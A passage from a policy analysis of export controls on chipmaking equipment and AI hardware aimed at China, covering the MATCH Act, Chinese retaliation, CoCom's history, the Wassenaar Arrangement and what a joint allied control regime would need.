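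The resemblance is political as well as legal. Reagan had ended an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, and in July 1982 he extended the agreement under which American farmers sold it grain. European governments asked why their engineers should lose contracts while American farmers kept their sales. The Dutch could raise the same objection about Nvidia's sales to China.

ASML is in a weaker position than the turbine makers were, however. The French could make General Electric's rotors themselves, but nothing can quickly replace Cymer's light sources in the scanners that use them. Scanners also need parts and software for as long as they run, unlike compressors, which work once delivered. The compressors were already at sea by the time the United States punished Dresser France, but if Washington cut off parts in 2027, even the scanners SMIC had already received would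 be affected.

In 1982, however, no American industry depended on the turbines John Brown made in Scotland, whereas Intel and Micron cannot make their best chips without ASML. Washington's penalties would therefore have to stop ASML's Chinese business without damaging the rest of its business.

The two sides also disagree less than they did over the Soviet gas pipeline. Western Europe wanted the gas and, in a recession, the jobs that came with the pipeline. The Dutch government has accepted since 2019 that some machines should not go to China. It is arguing about older machines, repairs and who decides, which leaves more room for a settlement.

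The last difference is that the president would have less freedom to back down. Reagan chose the sanctions and could drop them when they became too damaging. Under the MATCH Act, Trump or a successor would be dropping measures that Congress had ordered. That makes the threat more believable, but it may make it harder to compromise with an ally that offers less than the act requires.

### How China can punish an ally that agrees

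Unlike the Soviet Union, China can do a great deal of economic harm to the Netherlands and Japan, mainly because it refines most of the world's rare earths. These metals are in the strong magnets used in cars, wind turbines and ASML's machines.

On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their controls on DUV machines, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. In December 2024, a day after BIS issued its new tool controls, China banned their export to the United States. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths and their magnets. The requirement applied to every country, and Suzuki had to stop making one of its cars in Japan for lack of parts.

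In October 2025 Beijing went further and adopted the American legal method of claiming control over foreign-made goods. Its rule covered goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and Beijing said it would review case by case any license applications involving advanced chips or the tools to make them. Under the rule, ASML could have needed Chinese permission to deliver a scanner to Taiwan. China suspended the rule a month later under the trade truce, but could restore it if the MATCH Act passed.

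The Netherlands has already seen how quickly a dispute with China over one company can affect European car factories. In September 2025 the Dutch government took power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, mainly because of how the owner was running it, not because of export controls. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages many of the simple chips that carmakers use. Honda cut production and other manufacturers warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

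Japan has faced Chinese export restrictions, or threats of retaliation, more than once. China held back rare earths in 2010 during a dispute over islands that both countries claim. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and that Toyota feared for its supply of minerals. In January 2026, during a quarrel over Taiwan, China banned exports to Japan of goods with military uses if they might strengthen Japan's armed forces.

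Beijing has not said what it would do about the MATCH Act. In April, its embassy in Washington accused the United States of trying to "coerce other countries into joining its technological blockade". In July, when senators moved to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A 2021 Chinese law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign sanctions against them. ASML, which employs many people in China, could face such a suit for obeying Washington.

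Retaliating would hurt China, since its chipmakers need Dutch parts and Japanese chemicals. Each time China restricts rare earth exports, it also encourages customers to find other suppliers. Japan has cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60% since 2010. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and the act's deadline would arrive in months.

The table sets out the choice this leaves the Dutch government.

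| Outcome | ASML's restricted sales | Who controls Dutch exports | Likely target of Chinese reprisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands matches | Lost | The Hague | The Netherlands |
| It refuses and Washington acts | Lost, if ASML obeys | Washington | The United States, and perhaps ASML |
| It refuses and Washington backs down | Kept | The Hague | Probably nobody |

The Dutch would prefer to refuse and have Washington do nothing, and Trump's record gives them some reason to hope for that. Even if they were sure that Washington would act, matching its controls might not be better than being overruled. ASML loses the same sales either way. Matching lets the Netherlands keep its own licensing system and some influence over the list of controlled items, but it also brings more of the blame, because a minister who has been overruled can tell Beijing that the Americans made the decision.

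So a believable threat may stop ASML's sales without persuading the Dutch government to cooperate, and Washington would need Dutch customs officers and investigators to enforce the ban. To make matching US controls the better choice for an ally, the United States would have to offer something it can withhold from a country that refuses, such as help when China cuts off supplies. Both bills require officials to brief Congress on incentives within 90 days, but leave the choice of incentives to them.

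## What would a joint control regime have to contain?

Under a joint regime, each supplier government would enforce the same controls on its own companies, so Washington would not need to claim authority over Dutch or Japanese machines. Western governments ran such a regime against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, does much less.

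### How CoCom worked

CoCom was an informal committee in Paris with no founding treaty. By 1990 its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies study of American export controls, traces the Western policy to NATO's decision to rely on better technology because it could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks. That reliance gave its members a shared reason to keep the technology to themselves.

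The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses, and reviewed them fully every four years. They embargoed the most sensitive industrial goods by default, and a government that wanted to allow a sale had to ask the others for an exception. For some other items, they had agreed in advance when they would look favourably on a request. Each government could approve sales of the least sensitive goods by itself.

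Every joint decision required that no member object, which made controls hard to adopt and, once adopted, hard for a member to escape. Any member could keep an item off the list. If France wanted to let a company sell Moscow a computer from the embargoed category, any of the other sixteen governments could stop it.

It also allowed one determined member to turn a licensing system into an embargo. In the late 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it opposed all exceptions for the Soviet Union until 1989. China was a CoCom target too, but from 1985 the members let it buy more advanced goods than the Soviet Union could.

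### The milling machines

CoCom left enforcement to its members. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines suitable for shaping ship propellers. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the electronic controls. The machines could produce quieter propellers, which make submarines harder to find.

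King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* reports that both companies got their governments' permission by making false statements. In Japan, the paperwork described a simpler machine that CoCom did not restrict, so Japanese officials had no reason to ask for an exception and the other members had no chance to object.

CoCom's own procedures did not uncover the sale. In one account given by King's College London, an employee of the trading company that handled the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then contacted CoCom. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. How much the machines contributed to this is disputed, because the Soviet navy had begun making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

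A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine ¥2 million, about $16,000 at the time, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties in 1988. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred their parent companies from American government contracts. Japan had already amended its export law in 1987. According to the National Academies, the trade ministry previously had established authority to limit exports only for economic reasons, and the amendment added international security.

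CoCom's members also began to work out a minimum standard for licensing and enforcement, and in June 1990 they promised to meet it by the following April. They insisted that their measures had to be equally effective but did not have to be identical. The National Academies point out that this made it hard to say what was wrong with any one country's system.

### Why Wassenaar cannot do the same job

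CoCom closed in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar now has 42 members, including Russia, which was CoCom's main target. Russia can block any addition to the common list that would restrict its partner China.

Even without Russia, Wassenaar would be too weak for a policy of denial. Each member decides on its own exports, and no member can stop another's sale. If the Netherlands refuses to license a machine for a Chinese factory and another member then approves an identical sale, the second member only has to report the sale, normally within two months, and by then the machine may be running. The arrangement is not legally binding. Under its founding document, it is not directed against any state or group of states, so an agreement aimed at China would fit poorly there. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members.

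Wassenaar is still useful for definitions. Governments that want to control a new kind of etching machine can use the arrangement's technical language and adopt the control together outside it.

### Ten elements

The table lists the elements a regime for AI hardware would need. A country listed under "who lacks it" may already have part of the element.

| Element | Purpose | Who lacks it | What would have to change |
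|---|---|---|---|
| Common list | Stop China buying from one member what another refuses | The Dutch, Japanese and American lists differ; South Korea did not join the 2023 measures | Dutch and Japanese ministerial rules; South Korea's list of strategic goods |
| Common policy of denial | Make a licence requirement mean the same everywhere | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Nothing, if they refuse each application; a formal presumption may need a change to the EU's Dual-Use Regulation |
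| Named factories | Catch ordinary tools going to advanced plants | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | EU or national rules based on the buyer; an order under Japan's foreign trade act |
| Servicing and parts | Stop China keeping installed machines in production | Netherlands, Japan | Rules under the Dutch Strategic Services Act; a Japanese order or amendment covering repairs |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Slow the development of substitutes | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | The same kind of buyer-based rule as for factories |
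| Memory and foundry services | Stop China buying the parts of an accelerator it cannot make | South Korea and Taiwan, which lean on American rules | The control lists under their foreign trade acts |
| Remote access | Stop China renting what it cannot import | Every country; the United States acts only through conditions on shipments | New laws on computing services, such as the Remote Access Security Act |
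| Shared customs and licence data | Reveal a buyer that orders from several countries | All | Confidentiality rules, including those in the US Export Control Reform Act |
| Inspectors | Check that goods are where the paperwork puts them | All; the United States has about a dozen officers abroad | Agreements with host governments |
| Quick updating | Keep up with new products | The EU above all | A deadline in the agreement itself |

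**The list** needs a test that keeps it short. CoCom's members listed goods in which the other side had a shortage too severe to overcome in a reasonable time during a war. The MATCH Act similarly tests whether China can replace a tool in quantity and at comparable quality. Under either test, members should drop an item once China makes a good one, because the control then costs them sales without denying China anything.

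The stated purpose of the controls also matters legally. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) base their case for rallying America's partners on China's military ambitions. The Dutch national control list is based on public security, so this argument suits the Dutch better than one about preserving an American lead in commercial AI.

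**A common policy of denial** would face the same difficulty CoCom had with "equally effective" controls. If the Dutch kept their case-by-case system, nobody outside their government would know how many applications they refused. Members would have to report each licence they granted, naming the machine and the factory, so that the others could count deliveries.

They would also need a rule for disagreements. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group founded in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles, offers a compromise between CoCom's veto and Wassenaar's freedom. Its members make their own decisions but have agreed not to undercut one another's refusals, according to the National Academies. Under the same rule, if Japan refused to sell a coating machine to SMIC, the Netherlands would refuse to sell an equivalent. That would stop a buyer from shopping around after a refusal, but it would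 have no effect if every member approved the sale.

Controls on **servicing** have to cover the companies that supply the toolmakers. ChinaTalk finds the MATCH Act vague on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers for a scanner that ASML is no longer allowed to service, and expects American officials to enforce only the minimum. A joint text could settle the question by naming the parts that wear out.

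**Memory and foundry services** would need new rules even though SK Hynix and TSMC already comply with American ones. A trader who smuggles high-bandwidth memory out of South Korea but breaks only American law has little to fear from Korean customs officers. South Korea restricts exports of its memory technology, but that control covers know-how, so finished memory would need a separate one.

**Customs data and inspections** require cooperation from countries that make no tools. CoCom's members faced the same problem and asked governments outside the group to do five things: certify imports and confirm their arrival, control re-exports of restricted goods, control exports of similar goods made at home, allow checks before licensing and after delivery, and help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

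The first of these requests would have helped against the smuggling of AI servers. A buyer posing as the end user has only had to convince an American manufacturer. Under a certificate system, it would also have made a promise to its own government, which could prosecute it without waiting for evidence from the United States. However, the National Academies found that most CoCom members rarely restricted sales of controlled industrial goods to countries outside the Soviet bloc. Much the same gap allowed goods to pass through Malaysia and Singapore before November 2026.

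**Updates** to the control list would have to come more often than under CoCom's four-year cycle, since Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips roughly every year. The Dutch and Japanese can change their lists by ministerial rule, so the slow part is getting governments to agree. One solution would be to let any member that makes a product impose a temporary control on it. The other members would copy the control at once, and it would lapse after, say, 90 days unless they confirmed it. Chinese buyers would then have less time to stockpile while officials negotiated.

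### Three suppliers of one tool

Suppose an American, a Dutch and a Japanese company make equally good versions of a deposition machine. Each builds 100 a year and sells 30 to China and 70 elsewhere, at $5 million apiece. The American and Dutch governments then ban sales to China, but Japan does not.

The Japanese company can replace its rivals in China without building a bigger factory. Those rivals now have 60 machines a year that they can't sell to China. If the Japanese company's customers in Taiwan or Texas buy those machines, it can send China the ones it would have sold to those customers.

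| Situation | American and Dutch sales to China | Japanese sales to China | China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| First year of the ban | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| After other customers have switched | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| If Japan joins the ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first year is harder for China because chipmakers test an unfamiliar machine for months before they trust it in production. In this example, only 20 of the Japanese company's other sales can move to its rivals that year. China can still buy machines, but it gets 40 fewer than it wanted and has to take whatever model the Japanese company offers. If the price rises to $7 million a machine, China will also pay an extra $180 million a year once it is buying 90 again.

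Under American export law, an item has "foreign availability" if a foreign source can supply enough of it, at comparable quality, to make a licence requirement ineffective. A ban on AI hardware might therefore work for a year and then stop working, with no change in the rules, because foreign suppliers had begun to produce enough comparable hardware.

The example also shows why the last supplier is the hardest to recruit. Japan gives up more by joining the ban if the other two governments enforce it well. If Japan stays out, the Japanese company eventually earns $680 million a year, from 90 machines at $7 million and 10 at $5 million, compared with $350 million from 70 machines if Japan joins.

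Only ASML makes EUV machines, so when the Dutch government refused to let it sell them to China, China had no other supplier to turn to. One government can maintain such a ban alone, whereas a ban on the deposition machine fails unless all three governments take part. But even when there is only one supplier, China can still make what the banned machine produces if another machine can do the job less well. SMIC, for example, uses immersion machines to print what TSMC prints with EUV.

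Immersion machines fall between the two cases. ASML ships about 90 of every 100 and Nikon most of the rest. If China wanted 30 a year and only ASML stopped selling, Nikon could supply at most about 10, and only by abandoning every other customer. The Dutch decision would therefore matter most at first. Nikon could expand over several years if China promised to buy, so Japan would have to join before that happened.

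A large market share is a poor guide to whether one country or region can act alone. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. In the example, the American and Dutch companies together had 67%, and China still eventually got all its machines. The outcome depends on how much the remaining suppliers can make and how soon their other customers can buy elsewhere.

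### Who pays

The costs of a joint regime would fall unevenly. Chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese one and the third largest American one, according to McGuire in *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Andy Kim, 2026). If the Dutch government agreed to stop the trade, it would give up proportionately more than Washington would.

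The simplest remedy is to compensate ASML directly. If ASML lost €6 billion in annual sales, the middle of Morningstar's range for the sales at risk, its gross profit would fall by roughly €3 billion a year, because it keeps about half of its revenue after the cost of making and servicing its machines. If other customers bought two-thirds of the machines, the loss would be about €1 billion. A group of rich countries could afford that, but they would have to pay it every year while ASML reported large profits, which most finance ministers would be reluctant to defend. The EU would also have to approve the payments as state aid.

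Replacement orders would be easier to defend. Governments in the United States, Europe and Japan already subsidise new chip factories, and they could ask the owners to favour toolmakers that had given up Chinese business. This works well when chipmakers everywhere are short of machines, as in an AI boom, because the toolmaker might have found other buyers anyway. It does less to replace the income from servicing machines in China, and in a slump there would be few orders to redirect.

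Rewarding cooperation with market access costs no public money. In the 1980s the United States made its licences easier to get for countries that cooperated, and added further benefits as each country improved its controls. Finland and Switzerland received nearly all the available benefits, while Singapore had received only two by the end of 1990. But the other members of the control regime offered nothing comparable, and the National Academies found "no real penalty for noncooperation".

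Washington used the method again in September 2024, when BIS let exporters send certain quantum, chipmaking and other advanced items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls on them. A joint regime could also offer its members lower tariffs, quicker deliveries of the best accelerators, and a share of pooled rare-earth stocks if China retaliates. Members could withhold these benefits from a country that refused to join, though it would still benefit from a slower Chinese AI industry.

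The United States would also gain commercially if allies matched its controls. The National Academies concluded that American companies' complaints about export controls in the Cold War came almost entirely from restrictions that the allies did not share. Matching controls would put American toolmakers' competitors under the same rules, and Washington could pay allies for that benefit.

### What existing groups oblige their members to do

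Several groups already bring most of the necessary countries together. They differ a great deal in what they can make a member do.

| Group | Main toolmaking members | Duty when a member wants to sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea | Decide alone; report some decisions |
| EU export control system | Netherlands, Germany | Require a licence for listed goods; consult before approving a sale that another member state has refused |
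| US–Dutch–Japanese understanding of January 2023 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Unknown, because the governments have not published it |
| Pax Silica | United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, South Korea | None |

Of these arrangements, only the EU's is legally binding, and it doesn't cover the United States or Japan. The 2023 understanding brought together the three governments that matter most for chipmaking tools, but each then wrote its own rules, so the gap on servicing remained. In the "Chip 4" talks, which Washington began in 2022 with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, officials discussed supply chains but took on no obligations about exports.

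Pax Silica, the newest group, is an American initiative of December 2025 to strengthen the supply chains behind AI. Its founding declaration accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Governments of Japan and the United States, 2025). The signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" to build trusted networks and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. On export controls, they only "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their respective policies to protect sensitive technologies, so a country with weak policies can sign without strengthening them.

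Membership of Pax Silica has grown quickly, perhaps because so little is required of members. The Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece also joined.

On 15 November ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration goes somewhat further, with shared definitions of sensitive technology and five working groups, including one on technology security. But it creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进*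 (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网, likewise found no common control list and no binding limits on exports to China. Citing the Financial Times, it reported that the Netherlands and Germany were expected to sign within days, although some EU countries worried that Washington's rules were too broad.

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed American fund of $250 million for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, though the publication could not establish how much of it Congress had provided. The full amount would cover about a quarter of ASML's loss for one year on the milder assumption above. The State Department also plans to spend up to $50 million on a system that checks cargo records and flags suspicious shipments. This is close to the shared customs data that a joint regime would need, but the pilot is in Panama, and the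 known routes for AI servers run through Southeast Asia.

Pax Silica could still become a firmer arrangement. It commits members to "a process" of cooperating on aligning their export controls, according to a description quoted in Asia Times. CoCom had no treaty either, but it worked because its members accepted that one government's objection could stop another's sale, and no Pax Silica member has accepted a similar rule.

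### The case for a narrower agreement

Governments may not sign, or keep to, an agreement with ten elements across half a dozen supplier countries. CoCom's history suggests starting with less. According to the National Academies, American defence and intelligence agencies faced no real limit on how many items they could propose, so they had an incentive to list anything that might conceivably be useful. Each addition cost some member a sale, and the members that saw the least danger in an item had the least reason to enforce the control. The National Academies' study panel heard in Britain that CoCom should start again with no more than 12 categories of technology. In June 1990, CoCom agreed to write a shorter "core list".

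A narrow agreement might cover EUV and immersion lithography machines, their parts and servicing, high-bandwidth memory, and the few tools needed to stack that memory. China is furthest from replacing these products, and only a handful of companies make them. Together, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and the United States could control nearly all of the trade in these products. The Dutch have already accepted the principle of restricting EUV exports. Tokyo Electron could keep most of its etching and deposition business, which would make it easier for Japan to agree. Its Chinese competitors, Naura and AMEC, would also gain fewer customers than under a broader agreement.

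Compliance would also be easier to check, because several hundred large scanners, each with a serial number and a steady need for parts, are much simpler to track than thousands of valves and motors. If a member cheated, the others would probably find out from the parts orders.

Those who want full denial will object that the agreement leaves too much out. Chinese toolmakers could still buy foreign components for machines meant to replace ASML's, so the controls might weaken as China came to depend less on ASML. American toolmakers would still lose sales to Japanese ones in products left off the list. A government could answer the first objection by adding to the list lithography lenses, mirrors and light sources, which few companies make well, and leaving ordinary motors off it. Washington would still have to accept the lost sales or relax its own rules to match the list.

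A narrow agreement on tools would also do nothing about accelerators smuggled through Malaysia or rented in Japan. Stopping that would require help from countries with many data centres and no lithography industry, which have different interests and would want different rewards. Under a single agreement, Malaysia and the Netherlands would have a say over each other's controls, including those on Dutch scanners and Malaysian warehouses. Two agreements would probably work better, with a strict one among the few countries that make the tools and a looser one on certificates, customs data and inspections among the many countries the chips pass through.
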